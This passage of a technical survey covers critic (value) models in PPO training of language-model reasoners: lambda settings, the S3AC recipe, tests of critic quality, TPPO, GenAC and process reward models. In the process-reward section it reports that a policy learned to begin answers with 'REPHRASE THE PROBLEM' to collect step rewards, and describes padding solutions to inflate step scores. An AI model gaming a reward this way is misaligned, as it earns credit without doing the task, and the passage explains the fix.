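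Yuan and colleagues fix this by using separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. With $\lambda = 1$ for the critic, the target at every prefix is the final reward. This target is noisy but right on average, and the critic can average out the noise over many responses. However, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* that giving all prefixes of a response the same target penalises differences between their predicted values, which tends to flatten the critic's estimates.

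The policy is more sensitive to noise than the critic. With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, VC-PPO scored 34.3% with a policy $\lambda$ of 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99, and 29.4% with 1. In VAPO's experiments, using a single $\lambda$ for both networks reduced accuracy from 60% to 33%. When the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's later predictions replace part of the reward, so errors in those predictions bias the policy update. Yuan and colleagues argue that separate $\lambda$ values add no bias, but this is true only of the baseline that GAE subtracts.

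A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 looks ahead about $1/(1-\lambda) = 20$ tokens, however long the response is. VAPO makes this distance proportional to the response length $T$ by setting it equal to $\alpha T$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. Solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}.$$

Over a whole response, the weight on the final reward is then

$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}\Big)^T \approx e^{-1/\alpha},$$

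which no longer depends on the length. A token with a fraction $f$ of the response still to come gives the final reward a weight of about $e^{-f/\alpha}$. The table shows these weights for a response of 10,000 tokens. The two middle rows would have nearly the same weights at any other long length.

| Policy setting | λ | Weight at the start | Weight halfway | Weight at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
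| Fixed λ = 0.95 | 0.95 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| α = 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 | 0.14 |
| α = 1.5 | 0.99993 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Fixed λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

VAPO uses $\alpha = 0.05$, so early tokens still receive almost nothing directly from the final reward. Their advantages depend on changes in the critic's predictions over roughly the next 5% of the response, instead of the next 20 tokens. The longer horizon seems to help, since accuracy fell from 60% to 45% without the length adjustment.

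*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses $\alpha = 1.5$, which gives the final reward about half its full weight even at the first token. This makes training less dependent on the critic's later predictions, but it also penalizes early steps more for late mistakes. The papers do not compare the two values of $\alpha$ in otherwise identical runs, so the better choice is unknown, though it probably depends on how accurate the critic is.

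### The S3AC recipe

Shen and colleagues put these pieces together in October 2026 and trained models with 1.5 to 397 billion parameters. Their rewards are +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a success probability $p$ corresponds to a value of $2p - 1$. The recipe has four parts:

1. **Initialisation.** Draw the value head's weights at random with a standard deviation of $1/(H+1)$, where $H$ is the number of values in the hidden state that the network passes to the head. For their 35-billion-parameter model, this is about 0.0005.
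2. **Pretraining.** Collect rollouts from policies of different strengths and train the critic on them for two passes, with the final reward as the target at every token. Clip the gradient norm at 10 instead of the usual 1. Freeze the attention layers and, in models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, the router that selects them.
3. **Lambda.** Use $\lambda = 1$ for the critic and $1 - 1/(1.5T)$ for the policy.
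4. **Online updates.** Train the critic on each new batch of rollouts for two passes, compared with one for the policy, and give it five times the policy's learning rate.

Training and running the critic makes each policy update take 27–40% longer than in their version of GRPO.

The critic is trained on a mixture of rollouts so that its data includes long, correct solutions, which the initial policy rarely produces. For the 35-billion-parameter model, only 5.0% of the initial policy's responses over 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 policy updates. A critic trained only on the initial policy's responses could learn to associate length with failure, and would then undervalue long, correct solutions when the policy began to produce them.

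The critic pretrained on the mixture had a higher explained variance early in online training than one pretrained only on rollouts from the initial policy. The gap narrowed as the second critic adapted. After 1,600 updates, the policies trained with the two critics averaged 80.8% and 79.9%, respectively, over seven tests. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of variety, because the mixture was also much larger, with 327,680 rollouts against 65,536 and nearly ten times as many tokens.

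Mixing policies also introduces an error, because outcomes from stronger policies overstate the initial policy's chances of success. Online training has to correct this error. Shen and colleagues took their rollouts from several stages of earlier experiments, which a team training a new model for the first time would not have.

The small initial weights and the looser clip address a problem in the value head. For a head that computes $\hat V = w^\top h$ from the hidden state $h$, with error $e = \hat V - R$, the gradients of the squared error $\tfrac12 e^2$ are

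$$\nabla_w = e\,h, \qquad \nabla_h = e\,w.$$

The hidden state is large and the new weights $w$ are small, so the head receives a large gradient and the rest of the network receives a small one. In the first ten critic updates, the head's 2,048 parameters accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm. Clipping shrinks the whole gradient by the same factor whenever its norm exceeds the threshold, so a threshold of 1 would leave the rest of the network with a gradient norm below 0.1.

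Smaller initial weights keep the first predictions close to zero, which represents an even chance of success, but they do not fix this imbalance, because the gradient that reaches the rest of the network is proportional to $w$. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the critic's average loss over the first 20 updates was 0.72, compared with 0.45 at $1/(H+1)$. By the end of pretraining, the losses were 0.24 and 0.21. Setting the weights to zero worked almost as well as $1/(H+1)$, with a loss of 0.47 over the first 20 updates and 0.22 by the end of pretraining.

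The evidence for the looser clip is weaker. Raising the threshold from 1 to 10 reduced the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the final loss was 0.20 with either threshold and without clipping. Common optimisers such as Adam adjust each parameter's step to the size of its recent gradients, which may have cancelled most of clipping's effect. A threshold of 10 is still reasonable because it guards against extreme gradients.

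### Keeping up with the policy

As the policy improves, a critic that learns too slowly keeps predicting the success rates of an older and weaker policy. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) update the critic twice for every policy update in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, whose method helped train the open model GLM-5.2. With only one critic update, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.0% on the 2025 AIME and from 74.8% to 69.8% on BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems. The critic's explained variance was also clearly lower after about 400 steps, so this measure is useful for detecting a critic that has fallen behind.

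Hou and colleagues also introduced the technique of freezing the critic's attention layers, which S3AC adopted. They found that the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, mainly because of those layers. Training the whole critic lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME to 90.6% but barely changed accuracy on BeyondAIME, which was 74.5%, so the benefit of freezing may depend on the task.

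Another fault comes from responses that hit the length limit. A cut-off response gives little information about the quality of its reasoning, so researchers often leave it out of the policy update. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving it out of the critic's training as well is harmful, because the critic then learns the success rate among finished responses instead of among all responses.

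For example, suppose the policy finishes half its attempts at a problem, and 80% of the finished attempts are correct. The true value is 0.4, but a critic trained only on finished attempts predicts 0.8. At $\lambda = 1$, correct attempts then get an advantage of +0.2 and wrong ones −0.8. These average to zero over the finished attempts, so they don't reinforce finishing. With the true value as the baseline, finished attempts get +0.4 on average. In an experiment on programming problems, excluding cut-off attempts from both the policy and critic updates raised the reward among finished attempts, but the share of cut-off attempts approached 100%. Excluding them only from the policy update worked better, although reward still dropped sharply once, late in training.

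Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the remaining instability to problems whose rewards vary widely, because these produce larger critic gradients and can dominate an update. They divide each problem's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. They also split each batch of rollouts into four smaller critic updates, so that when an extreme response triggers gradient clipping, fewer other responses have their contributions reduced. Dividing by the standard deviation matters most when rewards are continuous scores. With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a problem with a 50% success rate and 0.22 for one with a 5% success rate, which is only slightly more than a twofold difference. The best scores fit this pattern, with relative gains over ordinary PPO of 15% on the programming task and 2% on mathematics, though the researchers ran each method only once per task.

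### Choosing problems before generating

Shen and colleagues also use the critic's value for the problem statement alone to avoid wasting compute on problems that are too easy or too hard to give a training signal. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards such problems only after generating a full group of rollouts, whereas the critic can estimate a problem's difficulty before any are generated.

The method converts the critic's value into a success probability $p_c = (\hat V(s_0) + 1)/2$, limited to between 0 and 1, and combines it with the record of past attempts. If the policy has succeeded $S$ times in $N$ attempts, the estimate is

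$$\hat p = \frac{S + 3p_c}{N + 3},$$

so the critic's prediction counts as much as three attempts. Both counts shrink by 1% after every batch of rollouts, which gradually reduces the influence of old results. Training then accepts the problem with probability

$$a = 0.3 + 0.7 \times 4\hat p(1-\hat p).$$

The probability of accepting a problem for training is 1 when its estimated success rate is 50% and falls to 0.3 when the policy always or never solves it. For example, if the critic estimates a 20% success rate for a new problem, the problem's acceptance probability is 0.75. After eight failed attempts, the estimate drops to about 5% and the acceptance probability to 0.44. Training starts with uniform sampling and introduces this rule gradually.

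On the 35-billion-parameter model, this selection raised the best average score from 79.0% to 80.5% with groups of eight rollouts, and from 74.4% to 76.9% with a single rollout per problem. It also reduced the number of rollouts discarded by dynamic sampling. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gains were only about 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from random variation. The rule also steers training away from problems that the policy almost never solves, even though a critic could find useful steps in the failed attempts. The minimum acceptance probability of 0.3 only partly offsets this.

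### Smaller critics and an on-off switch

*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (AsyPPO; Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) saves memory by replacing the full-size critic with two small ones and averaging their predictions. Two copies of the same pretrained model make nearly identical predictions if they learn from the same data, so averaging them achieves little. AsyPPO therefore divides the responses to each problem evenly between the critics, so that both train on every problem but on different responses.

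Two critics with 1.7 billion parameters each could reliably guide a 14-billion-parameter policy, but one could not. Peak memory use was about 20% lower than with a full-size critic. Larger critics improved the results further, but using more than two did not. AsyPPO also leaves out of the policy update the 20% of tokens on which the critics agree most, on the theory that there is little left to learn from them. Agreement could also mean that the critics are making the same error, since they start from the same weights. The experiments limited responses to 8,192 tokens, so they do not show whether small critics work for much longer reasoning.

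Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, keep an ordinary critic but use it only when its explained variance is positive. Otherwise, the baseline is the mean reward of the group, as in GRPO. At $\lambda = 1$, explained variance shows which baseline leaves less noise in the advantages. If $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of the true values, $\sigma_E^2$ the variance of the critic's errors and $\sigma_N^2$ the remaining randomness of the outcome, then

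$$\mathrm{EV} = \frac{\sigma_V^2 - \sigma_E^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_N^2}.$$

The advantages have a variance of $\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_E^2$ with the critic as the baseline and $\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_V^2$ with the group mean, so the critic is the better baseline exactly when its explained variance is above zero. Pan and colleagues tried thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2, and zero gave the best results. On most of their tasks, the method used the group mean more at the beginning of training and switched to the critic more often as the critic improved.

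The switch saves no memory, because the critic has to keep training even while it is not in use. The guarantee of lower variance assumes that explained variance is known exactly, but the method estimates it from one group of rollouts. Since a single figure covers the whole group, a critic could also pass the test by predicting well near the end of responses, where little remains uncertain, even if its estimates for earlier steps are poor.

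## Testing a critic and changing what it computes

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that a critic can look well trained and still give the policy little information about individual steps. Tests that compare whole solutions are much easier to pass than tests that compare steps, so a good score means little unless we know which kind of test produced it.

### What each test can miss

The most direct test is the squared error against values estimated by sampling continuations. Li and colleagues split this error into two parts. For one solution with $m$ tested prefixes, predictions $v_t$ with average $\bar v$, and true values $q_t$ with average $\bar q$,

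$$\frac1m\sum_t (v_t-q_t)^2 = (\bar v-\bar q)^2 + \frac1m\sum_t\big[(v_t-\bar v)-(q_t-\bar q)\big]^2.$$

The first term is the error in the overall level of the values, and the second is the error in their profile, meaning how they rise and fall within the solution. In the counting problem from the first section, the true values before the four steps are 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. A critic that predicts their average, 0.325, at every prefix has a mean squared error of 0.052, all from the profile. A critic that overestimates every value by 0.228 has the same mean squared error, all from the level, and correctly predicts every change in value between steps.

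Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, found a critic of the first kind. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained a critic on its rollouts and tested it on about 5,000 prefixes. On problems it had not seen, the critic's average error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 when the mean reward of other rollouts on the same problem was used as the prediction. Most of the critic's predictions stayed close to that mean, so it had learned little beyond the difficulty of each problem. Part of both errors is sampling noise, because the reference values were estimated from 20 continuations, and such an estimate is off by about 0.09 on average when the value is near 0.5.

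Explained variance is even more sensitive to whether a critic can predict a problem's difficulty. Suppose the policy solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that always predicts 0.9 for the first half and 0.1 for the second has an explained variance of 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, although its prediction never changes within a solution. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to use tools, computes advantages from the change in the critic's value across each segment. These beat advantages computed over the whole rollout only once explained variance passed about 0.60. A lower value may be a useful warning sign on similar tasks, but the example shows that a critic can pass 0.60 without distinguishing good steps from bad ones.

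Ranking tests remove the effect of problem difficulty by comparing prefixes of solutions to the same problem. The result depends heavily on which prefixes the test compares. In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared prefixes of successful solutions with prefixes of failed ones. Near the end of the solutions, an ordinary critic gave the successful one the higher value 78% of the time. To do that, the critic only has to detect that a solution has gone wrong somewhere. Choosing the best of several next steps is harder, and the reference ranking can be wrong. If each step's value is estimated from 32 continuations, two steps with true values of 0.5 and 0.6 come out tied or in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

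The last test checks whether the critic's value rises and falls where the sampled value does. Like ranking, it ignores size, so a small change counts as much as a large one. The correlation between predicted and sampled changes accounts for size. Liang and colleagues found that this correlation was close to zero for an ordinary critic in the two kinds of reasoning that made up about 90% of the steps they tested.

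An accurate critic can still produce a flat profile, because value measures the chance of eventual success, not whether the latest step is right. If the policy almost always makes the same mistake at some point, the value is already low beforehand and barely falls when the mistake occurs. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows examples in which the critic's value did not fall at the error that later caused a contradiction. Without sampled continuations at those points, we cannot tell whether the critic missed a real drop.

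### Direction accuracy near chance

In October 2026 Wang and colleagues published the most thorough test of direction so far, in their work on TPPO. At each of five checkpoints in the training of an 8-billion-parameter model, the policy wrote eight solutions to each of 64 problems. The researchers sampled 128 continuations from each of nine points in every solution, 10% to 90% of the way through, which gave 4,096 changes between neighbouring points per checkpoint. The ordinary PPO critic predicted the direction of these changes correctly 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, compared with 50% for guessing.

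The decline in the critic's score is harder to interpret than its low level. The test excludes changes where the two sampled values are equal, usually because every continuation succeeds or every one fails. The share of changes included fell from 67.5% to 48.6% during training, so the first and last scores are based on different mixtures of steps. Sampling noise also determines the sign of many small changes, which pulls any critic's score towards 50%. Even so, a critic that tracked the large changes should have scored clearly above chance.

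Li and colleagues trace such flatness partly to the shared training target mentioned in the previous section. With the same target $R$ at every prefix, the loss for one solution splits into two terms:

$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

The second term penalises any variation within the solution. Neighbouring prefixes also share almost all their text, so they produce similar gradients that push their predictions in the same direction. Over enough solutions the true values still minimise the average loss, so the difficulty comes from learning from limited data rather than from the objective.

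The proposed remedy is to train the critic at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a solution, with a fourth at 95% for long solutions. This reduced the squared error in the profile by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main positions. It also raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy on mathematics from 37.6% to 45.6%. With three randomly placed positions, accuracy was only 36.6%. That result does not fit the explanation well, because a random sample of positions has the same average loss, including the variance penalty, as all of them. Using fewer targets is evidently not enough, and it is unclear why fixed positions work so much better.

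### Adding up changes in log-odds

TPPO, short for tracking-value PPO, changes the form of the critic's prediction instead of the positions at which it learns. Wang and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. When the policy chooses token $a_t$ at prefix $s_t$, the new probabilities of success and failure are

$$V(s_{t+1}) = \frac{V(s_t)\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,R=1)}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

$$1-V(s_{t+1}) = \frac{(1-V(s_t))\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,R=0)}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

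Dividing the first equation by the second removes the common denominator and leaves the odds of success, $V/(1-V)$, on the left. Taking logarithms then turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} + \log\frac{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,R=1)}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,R=0)}.$$

Each token thus adds an amount to the log-odds of success that depends on how much more likely the token is in solutions that succeed than in solutions that fail. The same identity holds for a whole step. In the counting problem, the false claim that no number is on both lists lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.1. The odds fall from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, a factor of 13.5, so among the policy's continuations from just before the claim, the claim is 13.5 times more likely in those that fail than in those that succeed. In log-odds the change is −2.60. The correct first step adds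 0.41 to a starting log-odds of zero, so the total after both steps is −2.20, which is a value of 0.1.

TPPO's critic outputs one number $f(s_i)$ per position, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i\le t} f(s_i)\Big).$$

The critic still learns only from final outcomes. It minimises the cross-entropy between each $\hat V(s_t)$ and $R$, a loss that is largest for confident wrong predictions. Because the output at position $i$ affects every later value, its gradient is the sum of the later errors,

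$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\ge i}\big(\hat V(s_t)-R\big).$$

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayes identity does not guarantee that the outputs match the true likelihood ratios. Any sequence of values strictly between 0 and 1, including a wrong one, can be written as such a sum. The new form only affects what is easy to learn, since a prediction now carries over from one token to the next unless the critic changes it.

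With the policy fixed, the gain in direction accuracy was small. TPPO's critic reached 52.7%, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. On changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. Noise keeps even a perfect critic below 100% on this test, but the ceiling is probably far above 54%. Comparing two halves of the sampled continuations would roughly estimate it.

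### Whether larger critics are better

A larger network might help if critics fail because the task is hard. Shan, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Bringing Value Models Back* (April 2026) with scalar critics, which output a single number directly. They fixed an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained critics with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict its success. They tuned the learning rate and training length for each size, and trained each size with ten random seeds. On 14,190 test prefixes, the average error was similar at every size but varied sharply between seeds.

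Shan and colleagues explain this with a result from complexity theory. A scalar critic computes a value in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Transformers with this restriction and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve in parallel. But some decision problems have value functions that are as hard to compute as anything in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that some problems in P lie outside TC⁰. If they are right, no scalar critic, however large, can compute all such values. Writing out intermediate reasoning gives a transformer more sequential steps, and with polynomially many of them it can solve every problem in P.

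The argument shows that some value functions are hard, but not that those for half-written mathematics solutions are. It concerns exact answers on ever larger inputs, whereas a critic only needs a decent approximation at ordinary lengths. The constructed problems also concern the value under the best possible policy, while a critic estimates the success of the current one. Finally, the theory requires reasoning that can grow with the problem, but Shan and colleagues concede that reasoning is bounded in practice, and their critic can write at most 1,024 tokens.

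The variation between seeds suggests that unstable training is the cause. A limit on what the network can represent would hold back every run of the same size, so it would not explain why some runs are much worse than others.

Other results suggest that a critic's size matters somewhat but is not the main constraint. For ordinary PPO, Liang and colleagues found that much smaller critics had lower explained variance. Showing the critic other solutions to the same problem, labelled correct or incorrect, helped far more than increasing its size. With this extra information, a 0.6-billion-parameter critic reached an explained variance of 0.655, against 0.446 for an ordinary 4-billion-parameter critic. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), which tested models of 1.5 and 30 billion parameters, improved critic-based training by bounding the predictions and using final rewards as targets, among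 other changes. It concludes that critics have no inherent weakness in this setting. These results do not rule out a benefit from much larger critics trained on much more data, since the scaling test used at most 200 training steps.

### A critic that reasons before it scores

Shan and colleagues propose GenAC, in which the critic is a language model that reads the problem and the partial solution, reasons for about 300 tokens, and then gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10. Dividing the score by ten gives the value. GenAC splits the solution into segments of about 120 tokens, cutting at full stops and line breaks outside formulas, and scores it after each segment. Because the scores are whole numbers, the critic cannot represent changes in value smaller than 0.1, such as a rise from 0.50 to 0.54.

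Because values depend on the policy, the prompt also gives the policy's size and a running average of its recent rewards, for example 8 billion parameters and a success rate of 0.29. It also instructs the critic to judge the policy's ability from the partial solution.

Training has three stages:

1. **Imitation.** OpenAI's GPT-5 writes assessments of partial solutions to 12,800 problems, and the critic learns to imitate them. Its squared error against sampled values falls from 0.299 to 0.137.
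2. **Reinforcement learning with a fixed policy.** The critic scores prefixes and receives a reward of $1-(R-\hat V)^2$. Its error falls to 0.051.
3. **Joint training.** The policy learns from advantages based on the critic's scores, while the critic keeps learning from new outcomes.

The error before training is worse than that of always guessing 0.5, which gives a squared error of at most 0.25. For a prefix with success probability $p$, the expected reward in the second stage is $1-p(1-p)-(\hat V-p)^2$. Only the last term depends on the critic, so the expected reward is highest when the critic's score $\hat V$ equals the true value $p$. Skipping the imitation stage gave an error of 0.056, so that stage mainly keeps the length of the reasoning stable.

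GPT-5 had an error of 0.129 with the description of the policy and 0.164 without it. Being good at mathematics is evidently not enough to predict accurately how often a particular weaker model will succeed. Removing the description raised the fully pretrained critic's error only from 0.051 to 0.058. A critic trained on one fixed policy can learn that policy's success rate without the description, so the running average may matter more once the policy starts to change.

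For the ranking test, the researchers generated up to eight candidate segments for each of 1,024 problems and estimated every candidate's value from 32 continuations. The table shows how often each critic gave its highest score to the best candidate.

| Candidates | Guessing | Scalar critic | GenAC's critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

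GenAC's margin over guessing is about twice the scalar critic's with two candidates and 2.6 times with eight. This is stronger evidence than TPPO's direction accuracy that a critic can evaluate individual steps. GenAC's critic was also more accurate on unfamiliar problems, with a squared error of 0.030 on graduate-level science questions versus the scalar critic's 0.058. This matters in training because the policy's solutions gradually move away from those the critic was pretrained on.

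### Better steps or better levels

TPPO and GenAC each trained a better policy than an ordinary critic did. The obvious explanation is that the policy received more accurate credit for individual steps, but the main experiments of both papers used $\lambda = 1$. There the advantage is $R-\hat V(s_t)$, and the critic's baseline does not affect the average policy gradient, so a better critic can help mainly by reducing noise. (It can also affect which tokens PPO clips when training makes several updates on one batch.)

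A better level can reduce noise as much as a better profile. The variance formula behind EVPO, the method from the previous section that switches a critic on and off, contains only the size of the critic's errors. If the true chance of success is 0.2 throughout a solution and the critic predicts 0.4, successful solutions get an advantage of +0.6 instead of +0.8, and failed ones get −0.4 instead of −0.2.

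*Start Classifying* (2026) corrects such errors but makes no claims about steps. Its critic predicts a probability for each of 101 possible values and learns from targets spread over neighbouring values. PPO receives only the mean of this distribution, and its policy update is unchanged, with $\lambda = 1$. The critic's predictions matched observed success rates more closely, and average accuracy on five sets of competition problems rose from 15.9% to 18.7%.

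One result seems to support the idea that TPPO assigns credit to steps better than PPO does. Wang and colleagues compared the sign of each advantage with the sign of a reference advantage, which used the sampled value instead of the critic's. At the last four checkpoints, TPPO agreed with the reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO, while its direction accuracy was only 4 to 7 points higher.

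The larger gain is weak evidence about credit, however. Any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 makes $R-\hat V$ positive for every successful solution and negative for every failed one. Its sign can then differ from that of the reference advantage only when the reference advantage is exactly zero, which happens when all the sampled continuations ended like the original solution. (PPO's critic can predict values outside this range, which adds some disagreements.) Positions where the reference advantage is zero also produce most of the unchanged sampled values that the direction test leaves out. The table compares the gain in sign agreement with the difference in how many changes each run kept in that test.

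| Policy updates | TPPO's gain in sign agreement (points) | Extra share of changes kept in TPPO's run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 500 | 19.4 | 18.9 |

The two columns nearly match. The gain therefore mostly reflects how often each policy reached a point where the result was already settled.

TPPO's outputs suggest that its critic mainly tracks gradual trends. Their reported standard deviation is about 0.002 per token, so they would have to average about 40 standard deviations below normal to register the counting problem's fall of 2.60 in log-odds within a 30-token step. They could much more easily represent a slow decline over thousands of tokens. TPPO's critic also had a lower average error than PPO's at every tested position on AIME problems. It probably helps by gradually detecting whether a solution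 is going well or badly, even if it cannot identify which step was responsible.

The best evidence for local credit comes from runs with other settings of $\lambda$, in which TPPO stayed ahead of PPO at both $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0$. At $\lambda = 0$, local changes in predicted value directly determine the update, so TPPO's changes must have been at least somewhat more useful than PPO's. Part of that benefit may again come from lower noise, since summed outputs change more smoothly than separate predictions.

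Varying the batch size can also help distinguish the explanations, because larger batches average out noise. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, most of them on small simulated-control tasks. On mathematics, PPO with $\lambda$ close to 1 generally led at small batch sizes but no longer led once each update used 256 or more rollouts, as expected if the critic mainly reduces noise. On the harder control task, PPO kept its lead at the largest batches when episodes were long, so extra rollouts do not always make up for a missing critic.

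A more direct experiment would keep $\lambda = 1$ and replace each prediction with the average of the critic's predictions over the preceding tenth of the solution. This average is a valid baseline because it uses only earlier text, but it blurs sudden changes. If the policy learned just as well, the gain would not depend on locating individual steps.

In the meantime, the test should depend on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, squared error against sampled values is the most relevant measure, and a critic with a poor profile may still be useful. As $\lambda$ falls, the update relies more on changes in the critic's predictions, so ranking and direction accuracy become essential.

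## Rewarding intermediate steps directly

In the methods above, value estimates only adjust how much credit each token gets for the final outcome. Training can also reward intermediate steps by adding a score for each one to the outcome reward. A model that produces these scores is called a process reward model. Unlike a baseline, an added reward can change what the policy is trained to maximise, so the policy may receive more reward while getting fewer answers right.

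### Rewards that cannot change the goal

One family of added rewards is safe. Let the potential $\Phi$ be any function that gives a number to each prefix, and pay the policy the change in potential at every token:

$$F_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

(If later rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$, the first term becomes $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})$.) Over a rollout of $T$ tokens, the intermediate potentials cancel:

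$$R + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} F_t = R + \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If every finished rollout has a potential of zero, the total is $R - \Phi(s_0)$. Since $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the problem, every policy's expected reward shifts by the same amount and the best policy remains the best. This technique is called potential-based shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced it, partly to explain known bugs in hand-made rewards. The paper also proves that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless we know more about the decision problem.

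The shaping terms also cancel when summed from the middle of a rollout. The rewards from prefix $s_t$ onwards add up to $R - \Phi(s_t)$, which is the advantage at $\lambda = 1$ with $\Phi$ as the baseline. So when each token is credited with all the reward that follows it, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as using $\Phi$ as a baseline.

The condition on finished rollouts is easy to overlook. If $\Phi$ is a learned score that also rates finished solutions, $\Phi(s_T)$ stays in the total reward, and the policy can increase that total by ending in whatever way the scorer rates highly. This is harmless if the final potential is the true outcome $R$, because the total is then $2R - \Phi(s_0)$.

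### Paying for padding

Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to every reasonable-looking step, and a correct final answer adds an outcome reward of 1. A correct solution with five such steps earns 5.5. A solution that restates each line to make ten steps earns 9 even if its answer is wrong.

Another approach is to treat the scores as values and reward each step by how much it changes the value. The rewards then add up to the final value minus the starting value, so extra steps that don't change the final value add nothing to the total. If the problem starts at 0.5, the first step raises the value to 0.9 and the rest leave it there, both solutions earn 0.4. A detour that lowers the value from 0.9 to 0.6 and then restores it earns −0.3 + 0.3 = 0.

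Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) report in *Rewarding Progress* that a policy exploited this weakness when they rewarded each step according to how likely a second model was to finish the solution correctly from there. The policy learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" because this trivial step earned a positive reward, and it failed to discover that solving the problem would have earned more. Rewarding the change in the second model's success rate instead removes the incentive, since restating a problem makes it no easier to solve.

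### Where step scores come from

The first well-known step scorers were trained on human labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had raters label individual steps and trained a model to score correct steps above incorrect or irrelevant ones. Labelling by hand took too much labour to scale. *Math-Shepherd* (2024) instead sampled continuations from each step and labelled the step by the share that reached the right answer.

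A human label records whether a step is correct, while a sampled label estimates the chance of success after it. Neither measures how much the step contributed. A true but useless remark that follows a promising prefix scores well on both, because it is correct and the chance of success remains high. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which a step that lowers the success rate by 0.05 outscores one that raises it by 0.20, because the first started from a better position. They also report that earlier automatically labelled scorers had improved on outcome-based reward models by only 1–2%.

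Later methods don't use step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several, including one that labels steps according to the final outcome and another in which the model grades its own reasoning. The most influential idea came from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which trains a language model to judge finished solutions in a way that also produces a score for each token. Adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels to the training data did not improve results further.

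### PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, brought this idea into reinforcement learning as PRIME. The scorer is a language model $\pi_\phi$ that starts as a copy of the policy, and a second copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed. The reward for a token is

$$r_t = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\beta = 0.05$ only sets the scale. A token that the scorer considers twice as likely as the fixed copy does earns $0.05 \log 2 \approx 0.035$. At first the two copies are identical and every reward is zero.

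Each round of training has four stages:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers. Training keeps only problems of middling difficulty.
2. The scorer assigns a reward to every token.
3. The scorer then learns from the same solutions. Its token rewards for a solution are added up, converted to a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$, and compared with the outcome using cross-entropy.
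4. The policy learns from both kinds of reward through PPO's clipped objective.

Without discounting, the advantage of token $t$ in solution $i$ is

$$\hat A^i_t = \sum_{u\ge t}\big(r^i_u - \bar r^{\,-i}\big) + \big(R^i - \bar R^{\,-i}\big),$$

where $\bar R^{\,-i}$ is the mean outcome of the other solutions to the same problem and $\bar r^{\,-i}$ is their average reward per token.

PRIME's token rewards are changes in a running total, so they resemble shaping rewards. But the final total is the scorer's rating of the finished solution, which varies from one solution to the next, so PRIME does change the goal. It trains the policy to produce solutions that are correct and that also get a high rating from the scorer.

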